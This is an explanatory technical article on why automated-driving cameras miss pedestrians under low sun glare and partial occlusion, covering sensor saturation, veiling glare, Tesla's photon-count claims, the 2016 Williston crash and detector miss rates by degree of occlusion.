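# Sun Glare, Partial Occlusion and Missed Detections in Automated Driving, and What They Mean for Safety Monitoring

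## From camera image to braking and steering

In automated driving, software senses the road, works out what is on it, and steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Some of these systems help a human driver, while others drive with nobody at the wheel. Most use cameras, and a few use almost nothing else. Even a working camera can fail for a few seconds. A low sun can overexpose the image until a person in front of the glare barely stands out from the background, and a parked van or a pole can hide so much of a person that the software does not recognise them. In either case, the car may continue as if the road were clear. The danger depends largely on how long the failure lasts and whether a human or software notices it before the car has to brake.

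The example from here on is a car driving at 50 km/h towards a low sun. A pedestrian stands near a junction ahead, and a parked van hides half of the pedestrian's body from the car's camera. The car covers 13.9 metres a second. Driving software processes roughly ten or more images a second, so at ten the car moves about 1.4 metres between images.

### The processing chain

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the steps from camera image to braking and steering in a generic motorway system. Systems for city streets have more to deal with, but their steps follow much the same order.

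Light passes through the windscreen and the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels. For each image, the camera sets the exposure, meaning how long the pixels collect light and how strongly the electronics amplify the signal. All later steps use the resulting pixel values.

The detector then searches the image for objects. It is a neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled images. It draws a box around each object it finds, attaches a label such as "pedestrian", and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Boxes with a score of 0.6 are not guaranteed to be right six times in ten, even though the score looks like a probability. The software discards boxes that score below a fixed value, the confidence threshold. The remaining boxes are called detections.

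A single image contains no motion, so a tracker links the detections from successive images into tracks, which are running records of each object's position and speed. In the system that Becker and colleagues describe, the software first merges camera and radar data into a map of every object's current position, and a tracker then follows each object and predicts its path. A tracker can also keep an object through a short gap in the detections, but deletes it if the gap lasts too long. Another algorithm builds a grid of the areas that are free of objects. Where the software cannot determine whether an area is free or occupied, it can mark the area as unknown. In the scene with the van, the strip of road behind the van should be marked as unknown, because the camera cannot see it. But the pedestrian's visible half is in plain view, so if the detector misses it, the software may well mark that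 patch as free.

The planner uses the tracks and the grid to choose what to do. A common method, according to Becker and colleagues, is to generate several possible paths and pick the one with the lowest total penalty for things like closeness to obstacles, jerkiness and deviation from the desired speed. A pedestrian missing from the tracks adds no penalty to a path that passes them at full speed. Motion control then turns the chosen path into commands to the brakes, steering and motor.

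A separate monitor may run alongside these steps to estimate whether perception is working. There are several types of monitor, and depending on the system, they can trigger a warning to the driver, a lower speed, or a stop at the roadside. Becker and colleagues mention a system that lowers its maximum speed in heavy fog because its camera can't see as far.

### Missed and false detections

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the subject's basic terms. A frame is one camera image and the set of boxes that the software reports for it. Each image has a correct set of boxes, and a frame is a misperception if the reported set differs from the correct one. A missed detection, or false negative, is a frame in which the detector does not report an object that is present. A false detection, or false positive, is a frame in which the detector reports an object that is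 not there.

The confidence threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose that during one second of the scene the detector puts a box around the half-hidden pedestrian in each of ten frames, and in each of them also puts a "pedestrian" box around a litter bin on the pavement. The scores here are made up, but they have a plausible shape, with the pedestrian's score sagging in the middle as the glare gets worse:

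| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Litter bin | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the software never reports the bin as a pedestrian, but it misses the real pedestrian in five frames (4 to 8). Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces the missed detections to two but produces two false ones. At 0.3, the software reports the pedestrian in every frame, but it also reports the bin as a pedestrian in eight of the ten frames.

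No threshold prevents both missed detections and false alarms, and the false alarms from a low threshold can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for litter bins annoys its passengers and may be hit from behind. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent driving software, raises the same concern about emergency braking that triggers too often. The threshold also only filters boxes that the detector has already proposed. If the glare is so strong that the network draws no box around the pedestrian, changing the threshold won't help.

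The danger depends more on where and when misses occur than on how many there are. At a threshold of 0.5, the five misses in the example are consecutive and last half a second, during which the car travels about 7 metres. Five misses scattered over a minute would probably have no effect. Salay and colleagues account for this by defining patterns of misperception. One pattern covers drives in which the detector misses something within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of the frames. The example, with misses in 50% of the frames, would fit this pattern if the pedestrian was that close. They also describe a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic (the paper assumes driving on the right). If the detector misses an oncoming vehicle over several frames, the software can treat the road as clear and start the turn. Because missing a distant vehicle may do no harm, their safety argument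 counts only the misperceptions that could lead to a crash.

### Networks that merge the stages

Not every car separates these steps so clearly. In an end-to-end system, one network, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a driving path or into steering and pedal commands. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as a single neural network that runs from camera input to the car's controls and replaces thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They are enthusiastic about the approach and work at a university, not at Tesla, so their account is better evidence of the general design than of its details.

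The term "end-to-end" covers different designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that go directly from the image to an action, without detecting objects, from methods that also learn detection as a side task because it makes the network more robust and easier to interpret. Guan and colleagues find that many influential recent systems keep this kind of internal structure. UniAD, for example, contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers train all of these to support the final plan.

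Merging the stages does not restore information that the camera failed to record. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on making end-to-end driving more robust, found that an existing planner called SparseDrive-S performs significantly worse in low light and under motion blur. With blurred images, its planned paths led to a collision in 0.369% of cases, which a modified training method reduced to 0.208%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead had the model adjust itself while running. Under artificial changes of brightness, this reversed on average 24.7% of the loss in path accuracy and 32.2% of the increase in collisions, so most of the damage remained.

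Neither experiment behind these figures used a real low sun. Measures of this type also compare a planned path with a recorded drive, so the planner's mistakes never affect where the car goes next. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that planners can do well on such tests by relying on the car's own speed and direction instead of on what the cameras see. Such a planner would lose little when its images got worse, so the measured drops may understate the effect on a planner that depends on its cameras.

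Almost the same questions about the pedestrian and the van apply to a merged network. There may be no box or threshold to inspect, but an engineer can still check whether the path allows for the pedestrian and, if not, for how many frames in a row. The trade-off also remains, since a network that brakes on faint evidence will sometimes brake for a bin. Finding the cause of a failure is harder. With separate stages, an engineer can look up whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner ignored a detection. When the whole stack is trained together, Guan and colleagues note, failures are difficult to localise. They expect that practical end-to-end systems will likely need a separate layer to constrain or monitor the network while the car drives. They warn that a layer that is too cautious leaves the car frozen in traffic, while one that is too lenient adds little protection.

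### Who must act when perception fails

Two cars with identical cameras and software can carry different risks, depending on who has to act when the software misses something. The usual scale of automation, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation in all conditions. Up to Level 2, the features only support a driver. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and "must constantly supervise". If the software misses the pedestrian by the van, the driver has to see the pedestrian and brake, despite facing the same sun glare.

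From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts avoiding crashes as part of that task. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach safety by itself, without ever requiring a person to take over, and this is what "driverless" means here.

At Level 3, which falls in between, the person may look away from the road but must take back control when the system requests it. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for that handover on a motorway, and they expect the system to keep driving safely in the meantime. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 139 metres in ten seconds. If the software detects the problem only when the van is 40 metres away, a request to the driver comes far too late to help the pedestrian, and the system has to respond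 without the driver.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version that Tesla sells to private owners, can steer, brake and navigate junctions for a whole trip. It is still driver assistance because, as Nebot and Berrio Perez state, the driver remains responsible and must be ready to step in at once. The robotaxi services that Waymo and Tesla launched in Austin, Texas, in 2025 aim for driverless operation, though Tesla began with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla uses only cameras, so it has no other type of sensor to detect what they miss.

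### A broken camera and a blinded one

A camera facing a low sun works exactly as designed, unlike one with a cracked sensor or a loose cable. The car industry treats the two problems under different standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without such faults, for instance because the system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Under the standard, manufacturers should look for both during design, in testing and after the cars are on the road. According to ISO, the standard applies to emergency intervention systems and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, which includes both driver assistance and driverless cars.

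Glare is close to a textbook example of this problem. Becker and colleagues, working from a 2019 forerunner of the standard, describe a car that is on the type of road its makers intended, in good weather, and then meets glare beyond the limits of its front camera. They did their analysis on paper, without simulations or road tests, so it shows that safety engineers had identified the problem by 2020, but not how often it occurs. In the scene with the van, the sun and the van are both triggering conditions. A self-test that checks only for a dead camera or a lost connection would find nothing wrong.

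## What a low sun does to a camera image

Glare from a low sun saturates some parts of a camera image and lowers the contrast in others. In the saturated parts, the sensor records only its maximum value, and no later processing can recover what was there. In the low-contrast parts, a pedestrian is still in the data but hardly stands out from the background, so better software may help. Whether software can solve the glare problem depends mostly on how much of the image is saturated, how much has only lost contrast, and where the pedestrian is.

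### Saturated pixels and veiled pixels

During each exposure, a pixel collects light and turns it into electric charge, which the camera converts into a number. Twice the light gives twice the number until the pixel is full, or saturated, and extra light no longer raises the number. Suppose the maximum is 4,095, and a sensor with unlimited capacity would record 20,000 for the sky next to the sun and 6,000 for a pale jacket in front of that sky. The real sensor records 4,095 for both, so the outline of the jacket is lost. Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, note that glare can blank out part of an image, and that its appearance depends on the camera's shutter speed and exposure.

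Veiling glare arises earlier, in the optics. Light from one point in the scene should ideally all land on one pixel, but Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024) explain in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* that some of it scatters inside the lens and camera body and lands elsewhere. A dirty windscreen adds to the scatter. The sun is so bright that even a small scattered fraction creates a haze over the image. According to Alam and colleagues, car cameras are prone to this because they typically use simple lenses without anti-glare coatings to save money and space.

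A veil lowers contrast without erasing it. If the pedestrian's dark coat has a pixel value of 100 and the wall behind it has a value of 200, the wall is twice as bright. A veil that adds 1,000 to both raises the values to 1,100 and 1,200, so the wall is only 9% brighter. The difference is still 100, and software given the veil's strength could subtract it.

But subtraction can't remove the noise that the veil added. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at random, and the variation in their number grows with its square root. If each unit in the example is one photon, the difference between coat and wall is about six times the typical variation without the veil, but only about twice with it. Subtraction restores the contrast but leaves the image much grainier, and faint details may be permanently lost.

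Some of the stray light bounces between the lens surfaces and forms distinct spots, rings or streaks, called lens flare. Flare can cover part of an object. It can also create edges where there are none, which may lead to false detections. Some of the detail under a flare survives if the pixels have not saturated.

The camera sets the exposure for each image from the brightness of the previous ones, so the exposure lags behind changes in light. When a car comes out from under a bridge into the sun, the first few images are too bright and large areas saturate. If the camera takes ten images a second and needs three to adapt, the car in the example travels about 4 metres before the exposure is right. Shaded areas can also be too dark for as long as the sun is in view, because the camera shortens the exposure to compensate for the sun's brightness. Sensor noise can then hide the pedestrian in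 the van's shadow.

### The range a sensor can record

Engineers describe how well a sensor copes with bright and dark areas in the same image by its dynamic range, in decibels (dB):

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(largest signal ÷ noise floor)

The largest signal a sensor can measure is just below saturation. The noise floor is the sensor's noise level in the dark, and the sensor cannot distinguish signals below it. Each factor of ten between the largest signal and the noise floor adds 20 dB to the dynamic range.

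According to the technology blog KOCPC, Tesla's cameras produce 12-bit values, which means 4,096 brightness levels, from 0 to 4,095. The dynamic range is 20 × log₁₀(4,095), or about 72 dB, if the noise floor is a single level, and about 60 dB if it is four levels. Manufacturers commonly advertise automotive sensors with a dynamic range of 120 dB (a ratio of a million to one) or more, which they reach by combining several measurements of the same scene.

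A multi-exposure sensor takes a long exposure for the dark areas and one or more short exposures for the bright areas, then merges them. If the short exposure is 64 times shorter, the sensor can record light 64 times as strong before it saturates, which adds 36 dB of dynamic range. Because the exposures happen one after another, a moving pedestrian can have doubled or smeared edges in the merged image. Noise also jumps at the brightness where the merging switches from the long exposure to the short one.

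A split-pixel sensor instead has a large and a small light-sensitive area in every pixel. Both can collect light at the same time, which avoids most of the motion problem. The small area saturates later, so it still works where the large one has saturated. But it collects fewer photons, so its signal is noisier, and it takes up room that the large area could have used.

With either design, much less of the sky around the sun saturates, which helps if the pedestrian is standing in front of that part of the sky. The sun itself can still saturate even a high-dynamic-range camera, and Alam and colleagues give the example of a bright sun at the end of a tunnel. Neither design helps against veiling glare, because the light scatters before it reaches the sensor. If stray light lifts the darkest part of the image to a thousandth of the brightest, the usable range is 60 dB, even with a 120 dB sensor.

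### Traffic signs in real sun glare

One way to measure how glare affects detectors is to test them on images with real sun glare. For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) recorded about 40 hours of dashboard camera video while driving around Orlando, Florida. They kept the 18 minutes that showed both sun glare and a traffic sign, and drew boxes around the signs. The resulting dataset has 2,157 images with 41 types of sign.

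The researchers then trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA, an older American sign dataset without heavy sun glare, on their own glare images, and on both. All the tests used glare images held back from training. The score is mean average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds signs without reporting false ones, over all confidence thresholds and sign types. A perfect detector gets 100. A detector's box counts as correct if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

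| Training images | Average of seven detectors | Worst detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA only | 34.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| Glare images only | 59.2 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| Both | 67.9 | 60.7 | 73.9 |

A stricter score, which also requires more exact boxes, shows a similar pattern. Training on glare images instead of LISA raised it from 19.4 to 39.6 on average. The paper's text gives an average of 42.3 for training on both datasets, but the values in its table average 45.3.

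The experiment can't show that glare caused the low scores of the LISA-trained detectors, because Gray and colleagues did not test them on similar glare-free images from the same cameras. Some of the shortfall may come from different cameras, roads and lighting. The glare-trained detectors also had an advantage, because about half of the sign types appear in only one video, so for some of these types the training and test images come from the same drive.

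The improvement after training shows that much of the information about the signs survived in these images, as one would expect with veiling glare, because a network cannot learn to find a sign that isn't recorded in the pixels. The dataset probably contains few signs that saturation had hidden completely, since people would have struggled to draw boxes around them. The results therefore show that training helps when glare leaves the object visible, but they provide little evidence about the worst cases and no direct evidence about pedestrians.

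### Removing glare before detection

Alam and colleagues tried to clean up the image before the detector receives it. They first photographed a tiny light source, a hole 2 millimetres wide in front of a lamp, and fitted a formula for the way its light spreads over the image:

g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

Here r is the distance from the source in pixels. The δ(r) term represents the light that lands where it should, and the other term represents the stray light, which fades with distance. The four p values depend on the camera and lens, though Alam and colleagues fitted a single set to several cameras. A glare-affected image is the true scene with every point spread out according to g. Software can try to reverse this spreading, which is called deconvolution.

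The brightest source causes most of the glare, but it often saturates the pixels that record it, so its true brightness is unknown. The method estimates it from the darkest pixels. Most scenes contain some spots that should be almost black, so any light in them is probably stray light. The software uses the amount of stray light to estimate the source's brightness, replaces the saturated pixels with that value, and reverses the spreading of light over the whole image. This can restore contrast to a pedestrian obscured by stray light, but it can't recover a pedestrian inside the saturated patch, because the software has only filled the patch with an estimate of the source's brightness.

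Alam and colleagues mainly tested their method on a tunnel scene in a laboratory, at different exposures. They treated the same software's output on the scene under even lighting as the correct answer. They compared their method with eight others on object detection, object recognition, tracking, lane detection and depth estimation (judging distance from a single image). Theirs did best overall, mainly in strong glare, but its performance also dropped at very high exposures. Networks designed to remove fog helped tracking in moderate to strong glare more than simple contrast filters did, but the networks also left dark spots that harmed object detection and depth estimation.

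A second test used night-time images from a car, with street lights and headlights as the glare sources. There, the new method beat the best existing one by 5.15% in object detection, 18.16% in recognition and 1.03% in lane detection. For a few selected images, Alam and colleagues also counted what the software found after each treatment:

| Treatment | All objects | People | Lane points |
|---|---|---|---|
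| None | 15 | 3 | 316 |
| New method | 17 | 3 | 388 |
| Fog removal (C2PNet) | 16 | 2 | 313 |
| Deblurring | 15 | 3 | 290 |
| Wiener filter (simple deconvolution) | 15 | 3 | 290 |
| Fog removal (PFFNet) | 14 | 2 | 193 |
| Unsharp masking (contrast filter) | 14 | 2 | 313 |
| Laplacian (contrast filter) | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Reflection removal | 13 | 1 | 313 |

Five of the eight treatments made the software miss at least one person it had found in the untreated images. The two additional objects it found with the new method were a bus and a street sign. With so few images, the ranking means little, but a car maker can't assume a glare filter is harmless.

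These results are out of date as measurements of current software, because the newest detector in either experiment dates from 2023 and many have appeared since. The end-to-end driving experiments in the previous section are more recent, but they did not include a low sun. Newer detectors do not remove the limits that come from the optics and the sensor, because they receive the same saturated pixels.

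### What photon counting could restore

Tesla makes a much stronger claim for processing. On a 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked whether strong light blinds the cameras. Chief executive Elon Musk said it does not, because Tesla uses "direct photon count", KOCPC reports. In Teslarati's version of the answer, he says that the usual processing "washes things out" when the camera points at the sun. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) claims that the network can reconstruct what is there even when a person would see only glare.

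Judging by Musk's description, "direct photon counting" most likely means that Tesla skips much of the usual image processing and feeds the camera's raw values to the network. This probably doesn't involve a special sensor. Alam and colleagues point out that ordinary camera sensors already count incoming photons, in the sense that their raw values are proportional to the light. An image signal processor normally turns these values into a picture for human eyes by filling in the colours, adjusting the brightness and storing the result with 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels.

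This can help in bright areas. Going from 4,096 levels to 256 merges 16 raw levels into one on average. Standard gamma encoding gives dark tones more of the available levels, so it merges even more raw levels in bright areas. With a typical gamma of 2.2, about 35 raw levels near the maximum share one output level. The processor may also turn everything above a certain brightness white. If that threshold is 2,500, a sky at 3,600 and a jacket at 3,000 look identical in the picture, though they are 600 levels apart in the raw data. In such a case, Musk is right that the picture looks washed out and the network can still find the jacket.

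Once the sensor has saturated, the raw value is 4,095 for both sky and jacket, so skipping the image processor doesn't help. The raw values also include stray light and its noise, and too long an exposure degrades them as well as the processed image. A network that processes several frames can use earlier ones to fill some of the gaps. It may infer that a pedestrian who was visible half a second ago is still there, which is often reasonable. Earlier frames provide no such basis for detecting a pedestrian who first steps into the road inside the saturated patch.

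Raw data are not automatically better for detection, either. Alam and colleagues tested gamma, logarithmic and linear encodings, the last of which is closest to raw sensor values, and object detection worked best with gamma. They attribute this to the detectors having learned from gamma-encoded images. A company that trains its own networks on raw values, as Tesla reportedly does, can avoid this mismatch.

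The only figures for Tesla's gain come from a vendor's blog post, BASENOR's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*. It says a January 2022 version of the software replaced 8-bit processed images with 10-bit photon counts in the network for static objects. Recall (the share of real objects that the network finds) reportedly improved by 3.9%, and precision (the share of its detections that are correct) by 1.7%. Even if the figures are right, they describe a modest improvement for static objects, apparently over all kinds of conditions, and don't show that the network can find a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

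There are also signs that glare remained a problem. InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better* collects anecdotal complaints from owners, including one whose car misread a yellow traffic light in direct sunlight and others who got a "check camera" message although the lenses were clean. More seriously, the US regulator NHTSA is investigating crashes of Tesla's system in sun glare, fog and dust, including a fatal pedestrian crash in November 2023, well after the change that BASENOR describes. Outsiders can't easily check how much the raw data help. In a letter to the regulator, Tesla requested confidentiality for its data from low-visibility situations "using direct photon counting", saying that publication would harm it competitively.

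### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

If the camera misses a pedestrian, another type of sensor, such as radar, might still detect them. But Tesla's driving software stopped using radar in 2021, and Tesla later switched off the radar in older cars too, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The article quotes Musk arguing that the cameras had become so good that radar "reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because humans drive with eyes and a brain.

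The signal-to-noise argument has some merit. When radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to select which sensor to rely on. If it treats a radar echo from a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily. Adding a sensor with many false detections can make the combined system worse unless the software can determine when that sensor is reliable.

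The comparison with humans is weaker for glare, because humans also drive badly in it. Gray and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation figure of up to 9,000 glare-related crashes a year. But people lower the visor or move their head, which a fixed camera cannot do, and Esfahani and Wang point out that they slow down as soon as glare affects them. A car can also slow down, but only if its software detects the glare.

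Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so sunlight has practically no effect on it. It measures distance and speed directly, but its picture of the scene is coarse, and a person standing still beside a parked van returns a weaker echo than the van does. Lidar shows shapes better, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Sunlight affects it somewhat because the sun also emits the near-infrared light that lidar uses. Filters remove most of this sunlight, but the rest adds noise, which can shorten the range and produce false points, especially when the sensor faces the sun. Jalopnik's statement that low-visibility conditions have little effect on radar or lidar is therefore more accurate for radar than for lidar, at least for sunlight.

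The argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail at different times. Esfahani and Wang recommend that a robot rely more on lidar and motion sensors to work out its position when there is glare in the camera image. For braking, the benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors' detections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in glare the camera misses a pedestrian 10% of the time and the radar 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects the pedestrian fails to brake only 2% of the time, but it also brakes for the false detections of both. If the software requires both sensors to agree, false braking becomes rare, but the car fails to brake 28% of the time, more often than with the camera alone. The software can get most of the benefit without the false braking only if it detects when glare has made the camera unreliable and then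 relies more on the radar.

### The Williston crash

People often cite a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 as an early case of a car blinded by bright light. A Tesla Model S with both a front camera and radar was driving at 74 mph (119 km/h) on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance for motorways, when a truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, killing the Tesla's driver.

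Tesla's explanation, in a blog post on 30 June 2016, was that the driver and the software had both overlooked "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). WRAL TechWire reported this as a failure of the cameras to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, reached a different conclusion. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes clear weather and a sun high in the sky behind the car. A witness said that glare was not a problem. The report found that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path.

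Both accounts could be true. A sun behind the car would have lit up the white trailer, perhaps making it about as bright as the sky, so the contrast may well have been poor even without glare in the lens. But the car probably would not have braked even with a perfect image. Its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Tesla's cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. Musk wrote in a tweet quoted by IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death* that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign", and a high trailer with open space underneath may have looked like one.

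The regulator's tests support the NTSB's explanation. On a test track, neither a Tesla Model S nor a comparison car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path, although the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes. None of the companies the regulator asked said that its emergency braking, up to the 2016 models, was designed for crossing traffic.

Williston is therefore poor evidence that sunlight blinds cameras. It is also poor evidence that radar would have prevented the crash, because the car had radar, and the rule for combining it with the camera made braking less likely. Newer systems that drive through junctions have to handle crossing traffic, so the design limit of 2016 no longer explains a similar miss. To determine whether the image was washed out or the detector could not recognise the trailer, an investigator would need the camera images and the software's output for each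 of them. The log from the Williston car contained no sign that the system had detected any vehicle or object, and the NTSB needed Tesla's help to get even that log, because no commercially available tool could read it.

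## Road users partly hidden by parked vehicles, poles and street furniture

A better sensor can reduce the effects of glare, but it can't see through a van parked between the camera and a pedestrian. If the van hides part of the pedestrian's body, the detector has to recognise the person from the part that is still visible. Whether it succeeds depends on how much of the body is hidden, which part, and what the detector learned in training.

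### Degrees of occlusion

An object is partly occluded when something in front of it hides some of it from the sensor, which is roughly how *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) defines the term. The degree of occlusion is the hidden share of the object:

degree of occlusion = 1 − (visible area ÷ whole area)

The pedestrian beside the van is 50% occluded. At 100% the occlusion is full, and no detector can find the person in that image.

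The edge of the image can also cut off part of a pedestrian. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count this truncation as a form of occlusion, since part of the body is missing from the image in both cases. On a car with several cameras, a neighbouring camera may show the rest of a truncated pedestrian, but it usually can't show the part of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

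An area completely hidden from the car's sensors, such as the road behind a parked van, is a separate problem from a partly hidden road user. The detector has nothing visible to detect there, and the area may be empty, but the planner still has to allow for somebody coming out of it. This is particularly hard at junctions, where a truck can hide a whole cyclist.

Annotators have to estimate the hidden part of a person in a photograph because they can't measure it. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used for CityPersons, a widely used set of street images. The annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, estimating either end if it is hidden. A box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall then represents the whole person, and a second box surrounds the visible part. The ratio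 of the two areas gives the degree of occlusion. This method works badly for poles, because if a pole covers the middle of a body and an arm sticks out on each side, the visible box still spans the whole person and the calculated occlusion is roughly zero.

The benchmarks also use the same words for different degrees of occlusion, as Gilroy and colleagues show:

| Benchmark | "Partial" | "Heavy" |
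|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | under 35% hidden | 35–75% hidden |
| Caltech Pedestrian | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 10–40% | 41–80% |
| EuroCity Persons | 40–80% | over 80% |
| KITTI | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

The pedestrian by the van would be classed as heavily occluded in CityPersons but only partially occluded in EuroCity Persons. Gilroy and colleagues avoid these categories. They identify which body parts are visible and add up their share of the body's surface, using percentages based on a medical rule for estimating burns. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) applies a similar method to bicycles.

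### Why detectors miss half-hidden people

A detector learns which patterns tend to go with a person, such as a head above shoulders or two legs in mid-stride. If a parked van covers the patterns the detector relies on most, its confidence score drops. The score can differ a lot between detectors. For one occluded pedestrian, Gilroy and colleagues got a confidence of 88% from a detector called Faster R-CNN and 22% from another called SSD. A confidence threshold of 50% would discard SSD's detection, so the pedestrian would be missed even though SSD drew a correct box.

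The parts of the bounding box that don't show the person can also mislead the network. Even a fully visible person leaves gaps at the sides of the box, and Feifel and colleagues check for occlusion only when the person fills less than 60% of it. If a van covers half the body, the van and background take up most of the box. The visible arm and leg can also resemble a post, and a dark sleeve may not stand out from a dark door.

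A third cause is a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one person. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. Feifel and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 (shared area divided by total area). For two boxes of equal size and width w, one shifted sideways by d, the overlap is

(w − d) ÷ (w + d)

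This exceeds 0.5 when d is less than a third of w. With the proportions used in CityPersons, a 1.75-metre-tall adult gets a box 72 centimetres wide. If two such people appear less than 24 centimetres apart, the software deletes one of their boxes, usually that of the person behind, whose score tends to be lower. This mainly affects people who hide each other. A pedestrian's box isn't normally deleted for overlapping a van's, because most detectors run this deletion step separately for each type of object. Some newer detectors are trained to draw just one box per object and don't need the step at all.

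Training data also contribute to missed detections. When Gilroy and colleagues sorted images from the KITTI benchmark by label, they got 1,669 fully visible pedestrians, 236 partially occluded ones and 208 that were difficult to see. A network trained on this mix gets little practice with partly hidden people, and the boxes it learns from are partly guesswork. The usual CityPersons score covers only pedestrians who are at least 65% visible, and Feifel and colleagues show that it can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car. Developers who keep whichever version of a detector scores best are therefore choosing, perhaps without meaning to, the one that is best at finding mostly visible people.

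Training detectors on more examples of partly hidden people has limited benefit. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) masked parts of pedestrians in the training images. This raised average precision on hard KITTI cases by 4.1 percentage points but did not improve results on CityPersons. Giving the detector an estimated distance for every pixel as an extra input reduced its accuracy.

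### Miss rates by how much and which part is hidden

In the newest figures, which come from the same experiments, the detector YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians on KITTI and 27% of largely occluded ones. YOLOv8x dates from 2023, so a current detector may do better.

Feifel and colleagues collected published results for ten older detectors on CityPersons. Each detector's score is its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians it missed over nine confidence thresholds. The thresholds allow between one false detection per hundred images and one per image.

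| Visible share of the pedestrian | Miss rate, detectors from 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| 90–100% | 5.8–7.3% |
| 65–90% | 8.0–13.4% |
| Under 65% | 32.6–53.3% |

Both these percentages and the KITTI ones show that the miss rate rises steeply once a large part of the body is hidden, though the two sets are not comparable because the KITTI ones come from a single threshold. Gilroy and colleagues found much the same when they tested seven detectors on 820 people who were 0% to 99% occluded. Detection rates generally fell markedly beyond 50% occlusion, and beyond 30% for the weakest detector. SSD and a smaller version of it still found most people at 60%, but they produced about a hundred times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN.

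Detectors do much better on people who are close and in plain view. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and tested them on 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to brake to a stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. With a suitable threshold, none of the detectors missed more than one of the 348, but they produced at least one false detection, nowhere near a real pedestrian, for every two images. At ten images a second, that is at least five false detections a second.

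It also matters which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Labels recorded whether each of 17 points on the body, mostly joints, was visible. For each point, they compared the miss rate when it was hidden with the miss rate when it was visible. With a threshold of 0.25, the average differences were:

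| Hidden point | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle | 21.1 percentage points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose | 4.7 points |

The detectors behind this average differed widely. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, and by 32.9 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector from 2025 that was not specially trained on pedestrians.

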